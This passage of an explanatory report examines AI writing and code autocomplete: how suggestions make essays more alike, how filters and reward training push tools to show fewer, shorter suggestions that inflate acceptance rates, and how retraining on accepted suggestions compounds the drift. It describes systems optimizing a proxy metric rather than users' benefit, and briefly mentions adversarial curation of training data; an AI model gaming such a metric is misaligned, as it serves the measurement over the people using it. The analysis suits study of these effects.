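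The researchers measured how alike the essays were by converting each one to an embedding and comparing essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. Similarity also rose within each country. The significance test for the cross-country comparison assumes that 6,960 pairs of essays are independent, but they come from only 118 people, so the result is less certain than its tiny $p$-value implies.

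Suggestions made essays more alike, even though the range of vocabulary within an essay did not fall, and among Indian writers it increased. One participant without suggestions described biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg, served with raita and lemon pickle, while another, with suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same setup with 149 people. All of them received suggestions, so the study can't measure the effect of having suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of the values the AI supposedly held. Their essays were less alike than those of people who saw no chart, and the AI-written share was 24% rather than 36%. The acceptance rate hardly differed, at 7.7% and 8.7%. Two other groups saw the chart after answering questions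 about their own values, and their essays were no more varied than those of people who saw no chart.

Not every experiment finds that AI makes writing more uniform. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays that people wrote with a standard chatbot varied about as much as essays people wrote alone, while essays written by AI alone varied 64% less than those people wrote alone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no homogenization among students with access to AI, even though their essays contained detectable AI text. The interface may explain some of the difference. A chatbot responds only when asked, whereas ghost text can appear at every pause, before the writer has chosen the next word. None of these studies compared the two interfaces directly.

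### When the text goes into the log

Arnold and colleagues measured how predictable captions were by how often the next word was among the model's top three guesses, which also measures the model's accuracy. The same model was right 55% of the time on captions people wrote without help and 61% of the time on captions they wrote with its suggestions. A vendor that tested its model only on text from its own users would therefore overestimate how well it predicts what people would write unaided.

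Testing on the same text would count against a better model. If a writer had "hitter" in mind but tapped "man", a new model that correctly anticipates "hitter" is marked wrong. The acceptance log has the same flaw, since it records a success for "man" and no trace of "hitter". Training on either the text or the log makes "man" more probable. Arnold and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both warn of a feedback loop in which future models learn from text that earlier models influenced.

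Autocomplete can make writing more generic in the first round without making it more so each time the model is retrained. Suppose half of all caption writers would choose "man" unaided, and a fifth of the others switch to it when the keyboard suggests it. The share of captions with "man" rises to 60%. A model trained on those captions still suggests "man" first, and if people's habits haven't changed, the share in the next captions is again 60%.

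The effect will grow only if something else changes. Writers might start to prefer "man" even without the suggestion, or a more confident model might offer it in more places. Training only on accepted suggestions could also strengthen the effect by repeatedly selecting the same words. The experiments don't show how much any of this matters, because none of them retrained a model on what participants wrote, and the caption writers used each keyboard for only four captions and a practice round. With more experience, they might have trusted the suggestions more or learned to ignore them.

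The evidence on whether people's writing habits change is only suggestive. In the student experiment, signs of AI text disappeared in a second session without AI, but a detector of AI text could easily miss a small shift in a student's vocabulary. The same paper cites evidence that exposure to language models has shifted people's spoken language toward words the models use unusually often.

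## How a tool learns to show fewer suggestions

A tool can raise its acceptance rate without making its suggestions shorter or blander by showing only those that users are almost certain to accept. Vendors have good reasons to hide some suggestions, because unwanted ones interrupt people. But the acceptance rate is calculated only from the suggestions shown, so it can keep rising as the tool hides more of them, long after users have stopped benefiting.

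### Why hold anything back

Sometimes the code written so far doesn't contain enough information for any model to guess what the user wants. Sun, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Complete It!*, cut Java programs off at random points and asked Copilot to continue them. Two annotators judged 200 of the 383 completions unhelpful, then looked for reasons in the code that came before. In 155 cases the programmer's intention was vague, and in 94 the names were meaningless. A variable called `ss`, for instance, doesn't show that the programmer wants a lower-case copy of some text, whereas `lowerCased` does.

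Other suggestions are correct but come at a bad time. Several developers at the company Jiang and colleagues studied complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration. In the logs, developers accepted more when suggestions came further apart, which fits the complaint but is only a correlation.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports a randomized experiment in which engineers kept the model fixed but prevented suggestions that a user had ignored from reappearing in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, which is evidence that some interruptions are avoidable.

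Vendors also save money when their tools make fewer suggestions. De Moor and colleagues report that at JetBrains, which makes code editors, only 31% of generated completions reach the screen. The others are often dropped because the user has typed something else in the meantime. Users accept 31% of the completions they see, so about nine in ten generated completions take computing time but go unused.

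### The break-even chance of acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues worked out when a suggestion is worth showing, using the programmer's time as the measure. Let $V$ be the expected time to check the suggestion and $L$ the time spent waiting for it, which counts only if the programmer does wait. Let $W$ be the time to write the code by hand, $E$ the time to edit the suggestion after accepting it, and $p$ the chance of acceptance. Showing the suggestion then takes, on average,

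$$V + L + pE + (1-p)W,$$

while hiding it takes $W$. Showing it saves time if $V + L < p(W - E)$, that is, if $p$ is above the display threshold

$$P^* = \frac{V + L}{W - E}.$$

If a suggestion appears without a wait and takes 3 seconds to check, 5 to edit and 20 to write by hand, the threshold is $3/15$, or 20%.

The derivation assumes that the programmer either accepts or rejects, and that editing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code. Neither is very controversial. The researchers also assume that a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders the writing that follows, which matters a lot more. If $W_r$ is the writing time after a rejection, the general formula is

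$$P^* = \frac{V + L + W_r - W}{W_r - E}.$$

If a rejected suggestion reminds the programmer of a function name and saves 2 seconds, the threshold in the example falls from 20% to 8%. If it instead makes them lose their train of thought and takes another 2 seconds, the threshold rises to 29%. How many suggestions a tool should show therefore depends heavily on how the rejected ones affect the programmer.

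The threshold also depends on length. In the earlier illustration, reading a suggestion of $n$ tokens took $1.5 + 0.1n$ units and accepting it saved $n$, so the threshold is $0.1 + 1.5/n$. This gives 40% for 5 tokens, 25% for 10 and 14% for 40. A single token is never worth showing, because its threshold would be 160%.

A tool that applies one threshold to every suggestion will therefore show too many short suggestions and too few long ones. With a fixed threshold of 25%, it would show a one-token suggestion that has a 95% chance of acceptance, although showing it wastes a net 0.65 tokens' worth of effort on average. It would hide a 40-token suggestion that has a 20% chance of acceptance, although showing it would save a net 2.5 tokens' worth.

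Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate $P^*$ for real suggestions. Their attempt to predict checking time from the logs failed, as described earlier, and they considered editing and writing times harder still to predict. One difficulty is that a programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion, so the log never contains both its editing time and its writing time.

That left the chance of acceptance, which they could predict fairly well. They point out that a constant threshold is safe if it lies below every suggestion's $P^*$, because the tool then hides only suggestions that would have wasted time. But they had no way to find such a constant, so they set thresholds by how often the filter could be wrong. For example, they required that users would have rejected 95% of the suggestions it hid.

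### Testing a filter on old logs

They tested the filter on part of the Copilot logs described earlier. The table compares the setting that hid 52.9% of suggestions with a milder one. Without the filter, programmers accepted 22.5% of suggestions.

| Suggestions hidden | Share of hidden ones that users had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost, per 100 shown | Acceptance rate afterwards | Rate if no accepted suggestion were lost |
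|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 1.3 | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 4.6 | 38.0% | 47.8% |

The rates after filtering are recalculated because the paper's formula subtracts too few acceptances, as explained earlier. The last column shows that a perfect filter hiding as many suggestions as the stricter setting would reach 47.8%. A filter that loses a fifth of all acceptances should not come as close to that as the paper's figure of 45.6%. The same error inflates the gain for the milder setting, which the paper reports as 7.2 percentage points but is about 5.8.

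Whether programmers would have been better off depends on how long they spent on the suggestions that the filter would hide. Suppose each acceptance saves 15 seconds. Per 100 suggestions, the stricter setting hides 52.9 and loses 4.6 acceptances, which would have saved 69 seconds. It saves time overall if programmers would have spent more than 1.3 seconds, on average, on each hidden suggestion.

That test is harder to pass than it may sound, because many suggestions get no attention. Programmers probably overlooked the single punctuation marks mentioned earlier, for example. Hiding a suggestion that nobody noticed raises the acceptance rate but saves no time.

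No programmer used the filter in the test, and Mozannar and colleagues say a user study is needed to find out whether it makes programmers more productive. They also say acceptance rate is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Filters in real editors

Copilot already had a simpler filter in 2022. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar (2022) reverse-engineered the VS Code extension and found that the filter was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 features included the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 0.15, the extension didn't send a request to the language model.

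An opening parenthesis at the end of the prompt had a weight of 0.932, and a closing one had a weight of −0.999. All else equal, a prompt that scored 15% with the closing parenthesis would score about 55% with the opening one. This makes sense because code that ends with an opening parenthesis is unfinished.

It isn't certain what GitHub trained this filter to predict. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that it was acceptance. The filter ran before a suggestion was generated, so it could control only when one was requested and could not directly favor short ones.

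Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that relies mainly on the programmer's behavior, such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, and ignores the text of the code and the prompt. When they added it to a coding assistant at their research center, it blocked 35% of requests. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% (427 of 2,319 suggestions) to 34.2% (486 of 1,422).

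The filter can't fully account for that increase by hiding bad suggestions. If it had blocked 35% of requests without losing any acceptances, the acceptance rate would have reached only 28.4%. In an offline test, it caught 41.6% of the suggestions that users rejected and 3.5% of those they accepted, which would give a rate of about 27%. Something else must also have changed. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign people at random, and only nine developers used the assistant regularly. Most of them were new to such tools and may have got better at using this one. They may also have paid more attention to suggestions once there were fewer.

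A filter can also be inaccurate. The company in Jiang and colleagues' study already used one called Circuit Breaker. The improvements they report over it imply that it was right 57% of the time on the company's logs and 38% of the time on a balanced sample of accepted and rejected suggestions, where random guessing would be right half the time. Their own model was right 92% of the time on the balanced sample, though the comparison is biased against Circuit Breaker if the logs contained only suggestions it had let through. One of their model's two most important inputs was how often the developer had accepted suggestions before.

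JetBrains has the best evidence on how filters affect users, because it ran randomized tests. Its trigger model decides whether to generate a completion, and its filter model decides whether to show the result. *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter small enough to run on the user's computer in one or two milliseconds. When training it, engineers gave less weight to accepted completions that the user later edited or deleted. JetBrains says the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code written by completion held steady.

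De Moor and colleagues later tested filters for the company's cloud-based completion and published more detail. Their main measure was the ratio of completed code, which is the number of characters inserted by completion divided by all characters written.

| Change with the model switched on | Java filter | Python filter | Kotlin filter | Kotlin trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
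| Explicit cancellations per suggestion shown | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% | −4.5% |
| Ratio of completed code | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% | −2.4% |

Completed code fell with all three filters, but none of the falls was statistically significant. The tests were small, with 640 users across the three languages, so they could easily have missed a real fall of this size. The offline tests also showed a fall, and de Moor and colleagues treat the loss as a real drawback of filtering. JetBrains' earlier statement that the ratio held steady may still be true of the earlier filter, but it included no figures.

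Users may prefer seeing fewer suggestions. They cancelled fewer, and de Moor and colleagues cite research showing that people feel more productive when they accept a larger share of the suggestions they see. But a team that looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rise by a third to a half and miss that the tool was probably writing less of its users' code.

The trigger model had a much smaller effect, partly because both groups in its test already had a filter. The model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think the change in the tool led users to behave differently, which gave it more occasions to make suggestions.

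### Training the model to stay silent

Cursor's engineers did not want a separate filter. They wanted the model that writes the suggestions to learn when to write none, so they trained it with a policy gradient. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

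$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows a suggestion only when $p$ is above that level. Any other threshold $t$ works the same way, with rewards of $1-t$, $-t$ and 0.

The reward also trains the model to write whichever suggestion is most likely to be accepted, because it subtracts the same 0.25 from every suggestion. If each token is 95% likely to be right, the earlier $q^n$ model gives a reward of $0.95^n - 0.25$ for $n$ tokens, which is highest for a single token. The table compares this reward with the same reward multiplied by length, and with the net saving from the earlier illustration.

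| Length in tokens | Simplified reward | Reward multiplied by length | Net saving to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 30 | −0.04 | −1.1 | 1.9 |

Multiplying the reward by length raises the highest-scoring suggestion from 1 token to 11, which gives the user 93% of the greatest possible saving. But both rewards are negative for the 30-token suggestion, so showing nothing scores higher even though the user would benefit from seeing it. And where the only safe suggestion is a single token, both rewards still favor showing it.

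Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving on to other places in the code. They don't give the formula, so multiplying by length is only the simplest way it might work, and the model that Cursor released may not have the bias toward single tokens.

The new model reportedly makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement in the rate came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

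The change is still useful. Cursor doesn't publish the original acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, users rejected about 30% fewer suggestions and accepted no fewer than before. The change would be less useful if the accepted suggestions had become shorter, and Jackson and colleagues give no figures on length.

GitHub's releases of its next edit model show that the acceptance rate can mislead when the number of suggestions also changes. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports the results. Each row compares a release with the model it replaced. The last column is calculated from the other two, again assuming that both models had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion.

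| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release was the weakest of the three by acceptance rate, but it was the only one that increased the number of suggestions people accepted. GitHub changed direction because developers had complained that the model made too many suggestions. Its engineers added more training examples in which the right answer was to make no edit, and adjusted the display thresholds. Developers hid suggestions less often after all three releases.

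Copilot's current model continues this approach. In the first stage of its training, the correct answer for 45% of the examples was to make no edit. In the reinforcement learning that followed, an edit needed a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 from the grader to receive a reward. When the reference answer contained an edit but the model made none, a separate grader scored that decision, and 0.5 was enough for a reward. The engineers found that models did better with real users when the grading was lenient about making no edit in ambiguous cases.

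### When restraint becomes near-silence

None of these products is close to showing no suggestions, but the acceptance rate can't be used to detect that danger. Suppose that at each pause the tool's best suggestion has a chance of acceptance between 0 and 60%, with every value equally likely, and that reading a suggestion takes 15% of the time an accepted one saves. The right threshold for showing a suggestion is then a 15% chance of acceptance.

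| Display threshold | Shown per 100 pauses | Acceptance rate | Accepted | Net benefit, measured in acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| 15% | 75 | 38% | 28 | 17 |
| 30% | 50 | 45% | 23 | 15 |
| 45% | 25 | 53% | 13 | 9 |
| 59% | 2 | 60% | 1 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 30%, users are no better off than if the tool showed everything. Above 30%, they are worse off, but the acceptance rate keeps rising until the tool shows almost nothing.

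Cursor's simplified reward does not push a model to the bottom of this table, because it favors showing a suggestion once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. A tool will show almost no suggestions if the vendor sets the penalty for rejection too high, or if the model's suggestions rarely reach the threshold. That may happen for some users and not for others. Thakkar found that Copilot's early filter gave PHP more weight than Python, and Python more than Rust or Dart. All else equal, a Dart programmer would therefore have seen fewer suggestions than a PHP programmer.

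Once a tool stops showing suggestions, it can also be slow to start again. Recent acceptances were the strongest predictor in Al Awad and colleagues' filter. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions and is unlikely to accept the next. Skipping that suggestion is sensible, but if the tool keeps skipping, the programmer can't accept anything, and the record stays at 30 rejections until some other feature changes the prediction.

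Policy gradient training has a similar problem. Let $s$ be the probability that the model shows a suggestion in some situation. In the usual setup, the average push that training gives toward showing more is proportional to

$$s(1-s)(p-t).$$

When $s$ is 1%, this is about 25 times weaker than when $s$ is 50%. A model that learned to hide its suggestions while they were poor would be slow to start showing them again after they improved.

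GitHub's first model for next edit suggestions made too few of them, although it wasn't trained on acceptances. GitHub trained it on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to change unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub found the problem in internal testing and collected recordings of real editing sessions to train a replacement.

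Copilot's engineers measure whether a model withholds suggestions mainly when users are likely to reject them. They take recorded situations in which users accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, and check how often a new model suggests no edit in each. They then divide the share of rejected cases in which the model makes no suggestion by the share of accepted cases in which it makes none. A model that never suggested anything would score 1, as would one that withheld suggestions at random. The first stage of training produced a score of 1.59, and reinforcement learning raised it to 2.23.

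Users can also request a suggestion with a shortcut. In their 2024 study, de Moor and colleagues trained filters to treat every manual request as a moment when the user wanted a suggestion, even if the user then rejected it. This keeps the filter from learning that programmers who get bad suggestions don't want any. This method works only for people who know the shortcut and use it.

The remaining option is to show some suggestions that the filter would hide and see whether users accept them. JetBrains does something like this when it trains new control models. It has to switch off the existing ones, since otherwise the log would contain only the suggestions they had let through. But users have a noticeably worse experience without the filter, so de Moor and colleagues get much less training data than they would like.

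## What happens when a model is retrained on accepted suggestions again and again

Retraining on accepted suggestions changes what the model writes, whereas filters and display thresholds control which suggestions users see. The change compounds with each round. The earlier example with brackets and blocks went through two rounds of retraining, but a general rule covers any number of rounds and any mix of suggestions.

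### Multiplying by the acceptance rate

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of suggestion $x$ among everything the tool shows in round $t$, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that a user accepts it. Accepted copies of $x$ then make up a fraction $p_t(x)\,a(x)$ of all suggestions shown. If the next model simply imitates the accepted suggestions, it will offer $x$ as often as $x$ occurs among them:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{A_t}, \qquad A_t = \sum_y p_t(y)\,a(y).$$

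Here $A_t$ is the overall acceptance rate, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. If users keep behaving the same way, every round multiplies by $a(x)$ again, so

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,a(x)^t.$$

After $t$ rounds of retraining, a suggestion's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by its acceptance rate $t$ times. If users accept one suggestion twice as often as another, the ratio between their shares doubles every round, reaching 32 times its starting value after five.

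Suppose a tool offers a bracket (1 character, accepted 80% of the time), a line (30 characters, 40%) and a block (120 characters, 25%).

| Rounds of retraining | Bracket | Line | Block | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 38% | 18.1 |
| 1 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 44% | 14.4 |
| 2 | 38% | 47% | 15% | 53% | 10.4 |
| 3 | 57% | 36% | 7% | 62% | 6.8 |
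| 5 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 74% | 2.6 |

The acceptance rate nearly doubles in five rounds, while the amount of text users get per suggestion falls by 86%. Lines become slightly more common in the first round because their 40% acceptance rate is above the average of 38%. Once the average passes 40%, they become rarer too.

Under this rule, each round of retraining raises the acceptance rate by $\mathrm{Var}(a)/A_t$, the variance of $a$ across the suggestions shown, divided by the current rate, so the rate never falls. The average of any other quantity $v$ changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(v, a)/A_t$. Retraining therefore makes suggestions more useful on average only if more useful suggestions tend to be accepted more often. In the example, showing a block yields 30 accepted characters on average and showing a bracket yields 0.8, but brackets are accepted more often, so the covariance is negative and the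 first round lowers the average by 3.7 characters per suggestion. A vendor could estimate this covariance from a single log before retraining.

### The convergence theorem

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for models in general. The researchers had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows four images for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in datasets that later models may learn from.

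In their curation rule, the model produces $K$ outputs and the user picks output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}},$$

where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much users like $x$. The next model learns from the picks. The theorem is that the model converges to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could already produce. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they all survive, in their original proportions.

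The proof assumes that the rewards stay the same from round to round and have a maximum among the first model's outputs, and that the first model gives the outputs at that maximum a positive probability. It also assumes that each new model trains only on the picks and reproduces their distribution exactly.

When users pick one of $K$ candidates, one always wins, even if all are poor, and no output's share can grow more than $K$-fold in a round. Ghost text instead usually offers one suggestion, which the user can reject. But Ferbach and colleagues show that as $K$ grows, their rule for picks approaches multiplying each output's share by $e^{r(x)}$ and renormalizing. This is the acceptance rule with $r(x) = \log a(x)$, so training on an acceptance log selects as strongly as a choice among infinitely many candidates. If users picked between two suggestions at a time, with the same rewards, brackets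 would still take over eventually, but they would reach 40% after five rounds rather than 86%.

Retraining can only favor suggestions the first model could already produce, but this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. A suggestion that starts at one in a million and is accepted twice as often as everything else would make up about half of all suggestions after 20 rounds. It would first have to appear in the log, though, and in a small log it probably wouldn't.

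The theorem also concerns the limit, which may take many rounds to approach. If users accept one suggestion 50% of the time and its only rival 50.1% of the time, the rival eventually takes over completely, but starting from equal shares it needs more than 1,100 rounds to become ten times as common. Near-ties like this also make the limit fragile. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that when some outputs come close enough to the best, a tiny change in rewards can lead to a limit that shares no outputs with the original one.

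Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model converged on airplanes within ten rounds.

A second experiment, more relevant to autocomplete, used as its reward the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely. This reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the shares of the ten classes still drifted apart because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An acceptance reward can similarly favor short suggestions even when length is not part of the reward.

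### What human-written data changes

Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data in each round is human-written text, in which $x$ has share $h(x)$, and the rest is accepted suggestions. The rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,h(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{A_t}.$$

This guarantees that the share of $x$ never falls below $\alpha\,h(x)$ after the first round. Zhao and colleagues also solve for the fixed point. In the notation used here, it is

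$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha\,h(x)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,a(x)/A},$$

where $A$ is the acceptance rate at the fixed point. The table applies the formula to the three suggestions, assuming that the human text contains them in the original proportions.

| Human share of training data | Bracket | Line | Block | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0.8 |
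| 10% | 84% | 10% | 6% | 73% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 62% | 24% | 14% | 63% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 30% | 43% | 27% | 48% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 11% | 50% | 38% | 39% | 17.7 |

Mixing in human text stops the drift before the model collapses, but how far the model drifts depends heavily on how much human text is used. With 10% human text, the model ends up about as bad as it does after five rounds of retraining with none. Even at 50%, brackets are three times as common as in the human text, and users get a quarter fewer characters than they did from the first model.

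Zhao and colleagues prove that when users pick among $K$ candidates, the model converges to a single fixed point if reference data makes up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the total, which is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. Ferbach and colleagues need the same threshold to limit how far the model can move from the reference data. Below that threshold, convergence remains an open question. For the limiting rule, which matches accepting and rejecting, Zhao and colleagues use a different method that works for any positive amount of human text in the example, where the text includes the most accepted suggestion and every suggestion has some chance of acceptance.

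In both papers, the expected reward still ends up higher than it started. This is good if the reward measures what users need. But if it only measures how readily they accept suggestions, the mixture still moves the model in the wrong direction, though not as far.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on the same ten classes of pictures, with simulated users who preferred airplanes and whose tastes shifted slowly toward what the model produced. In theory, this shift can entrench an early favorite. With no real images in the training data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. With 90% real images, all ten classes stayed close to 10% each.

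The second result goes far beyond what they prove. With this experiment's settings, their convergence theorem applies only if curated images make up less than about one in ten billion of the training data, but the experiment used one in ten. They acknowledge that the bound is a worst case, and the experiment suggests it is extremely loose.

Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of real data matters as well as the amount. They wanted each of four less favored classes to stay above 8% of the output. When half the training data was real images spread evenly over the ten classes, all four ended up between 5.9% and 7.7%. When they chose the real images to favor classes at risk, one third real data was enough. For autocomplete, this suggests adding the kinds of completion that are scarce in the acceptance log, rather than more human code in general.

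Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf had earlier been more pessimistic about fresh data. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), they repeatedly trained a small language model from scratch on logical expressions, with no user choosing among the expressions. When each model learned only from the previous one's output, all the expressions were correct by the sixth generation, and by the 39th the model wrote the same expression every time. When the dataset grew each generation, diversity fell by 22% over 50 generations if a tenth of the new data was fresh, and by about 11% if a quarter was. They concluded that fresh data slows the decline but can't stop it, and they expected diversity to reach zero eventually.

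That expectation doesn't follow, because if a quarter of all new data is fresh, at least a quarter of the dataset always comes from the original source, and a model that fits the dataset has to keep producing that variety. The process also involved selection. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 made likely tokens even likelier, so each generation learned from a less varied version of the last one's output. An autocomplete tool that always shows its most probable suggestion reduces variety even more.

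### Users who want different things

The rule so far assumes that all users are equally likely to accept a given suggestion. Zhao and colleagues let tastes differ and find that the average determines the outcome. Their model varies taste separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each one. This fits an acceptance log, where usually one person judges each suggestion once.

Suppose 60% of users like terse code and 40% like commented code, and everyone accepts suggestions in their preferred style 90% of the time and in the other style 10% of the time. Terse code then has an average acceptance rate of 58%, and commented code 42%. If the two styles start out equally common, terse code makes up 96% of suggestions after ten rounds of retraining, so the 40% of users who prefer commented code almost never see it.

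*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a more hopeful result. In its analysis, each choice uses one of two reward functions, picked at random with fixed probabilities, to rank all the candidates. If the two functions favor clearly different outputs, the retrained model can settle on a mixture of both, with shares close to those probabilities.

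This result differs from the previous one because of how much each group contributes to the training data. When users always pick something, a group that makes 40% of the choices supplies 40% of the data, however poor its options, but in an acceptance log, a group that gets bad suggestions accepts fewer of them and so has less influence on the next model. A vendor could prevent this by holding each group's share of the training examples constant. In the example, a 60/40 quota leads to a stable mixture of 62.5% terse code and 37.5% commented code.

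A quota doesn't protect against generic suggestions. If we add a bland style that everyone accepts 60% of the time, it eventually takes over, with or without the quota. Falahati and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that outputs outside the two favored regions always lose share. When they moved the two favorites closer together in a simulation, the model collapsed to a compromise between them.

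Their picture experiments also show less protection for minority preferences than the theory might suggest. When two preferences were used equally often, the output stayed varied. When one preference governed only 30% of the choices, nearly all the images belonged to one class. The theory for well-separated preferences predicts that the minority's favorite would keep a share near 30%, but the two preferences were probably too similar for that prediction to apply.

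Vendors also apply their own preferences when they choose training data. As described earlier, Copilot's engineers had a language model vet logged examples before training on them. If a check keeps a fraction $c(x)$ of the accepted copies of $x$, each round multiplies the share of $x$ by $a(x)\,c(x)$. A check that discards three quarters of the accepted brackets lowers their multiplier from 0.8 to 0.2. Lines then have the highest multiplier, 0.4, and take over instead. Blocks, at 0.25, still die out, so the check changes which kind of suggestion takes over but doesn't preserve variety.

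*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of two-stage selection, in which a model's owner chooses first and the public second. If both share some favorite outputs, only those survive. Otherwise, the owner's favorites survive, and the public's taste only decides among them. This second result depends on the paper's setup, in which the next model's distribution equals the owner's selection before the public chooses. If both choices act on the same training examples, the order makes no difference, because the fractions kept by each choice multiply.

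They also retrained GPT-2 with a simulated owner and public who both preferred four-word responses. The average response length settled at about four words within ten rounds. No people took part, and the reward was explicitly based on length, so the result shows how quickly a language model can follow such a preference but not whether programmers have one.

Some acceptances don't reflect the user's preferences, such as when someone presses Tab by accident. If a fifth of responses were coin flips, the acceptance rates in the three-suggestion example would become 74%, 42% and 30%. The ratio of brackets to lines would then grow by a factor of 1.8 per round instead of 2, so random noise slows the drift but doesn't change its direction.

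*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers people who deliberately choose badly, perhaps because a rival company pays them to. Wei and Zhang prove that the genuine users' reward keeps rising if it is positively correlated with the saboteurs' reward. If the correlation is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, even when real data is added.

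### Where real retraining departs from the rule

None of these experiments involved an autocomplete tool or real users, and a vendor's training would break several of the assumptions.

The most important assumption is that a suggestion has the same chance of acceptance everywhere. In practice, a bracket is useful at the end of a function call but not after a docstring. Zhao and colleagues note that their results hold separately for each prompt, so the model converges on the most accepted suggestion in each context, which need not be a bracket. Suppose that after a docstring users accept brackets 5% of the time, lines 40% and blocks 50%. Starting from the same shares as before, five rounds of retraining raise the share of blocks from 40% to 71% and accepted characters per suggestion from 30 to 46, so learning from acceptances works as intended in this example.

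The bias toward short suggestions remains within each context, however. For the strict users described earlier, selection still favors the first line of a block over the whole block.

Easy contexts are also overrepresented in the log. If users accept 80% of suggestions in one context and 20% in another equally common one, the first supplies four times as many training examples. A model with limited capacity may therefore learn the easy context better. But this imbalance doesn't compound each round as the shares of suggestions do, because users determine how often each context comes up.

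Real models also generalize, whereas in the theorem $x$ is one exact text with a fixed reward. A category such as "lines" contains good and bad examples, and retraining can remove the bad ones. Suppose half the lines in the original example have a 70% chance of acceptance and the other half 10%, which still averages 40%. After five rounds, lines make up 56% of suggestions instead of 13%, and almost all of them are good.

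The overall acceptance rate in this version is 74%, the same as before, but users accept 12.2 characters per suggestion instead of 2.6. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to write better lines or mostly brackets. Brackets still predominate eventually, because users accept them 80% of the time and lines 70% of the time, but their share takes 20 rounds rather than five to reach about 85%.

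Generalization can also do harm. A neural network doesn't store a separate probability for each suggestion in each context, so if it learns to stop early in one context, it may also stop early in others. We can't use the selection rule to predict how far this will spread.

A vendor can also stop early. In the original example, users lose a fifth of their accepted characters after one round and 86% after five. Policy gradient training moves the model in small steps, so a short run may amount to less than one full round.

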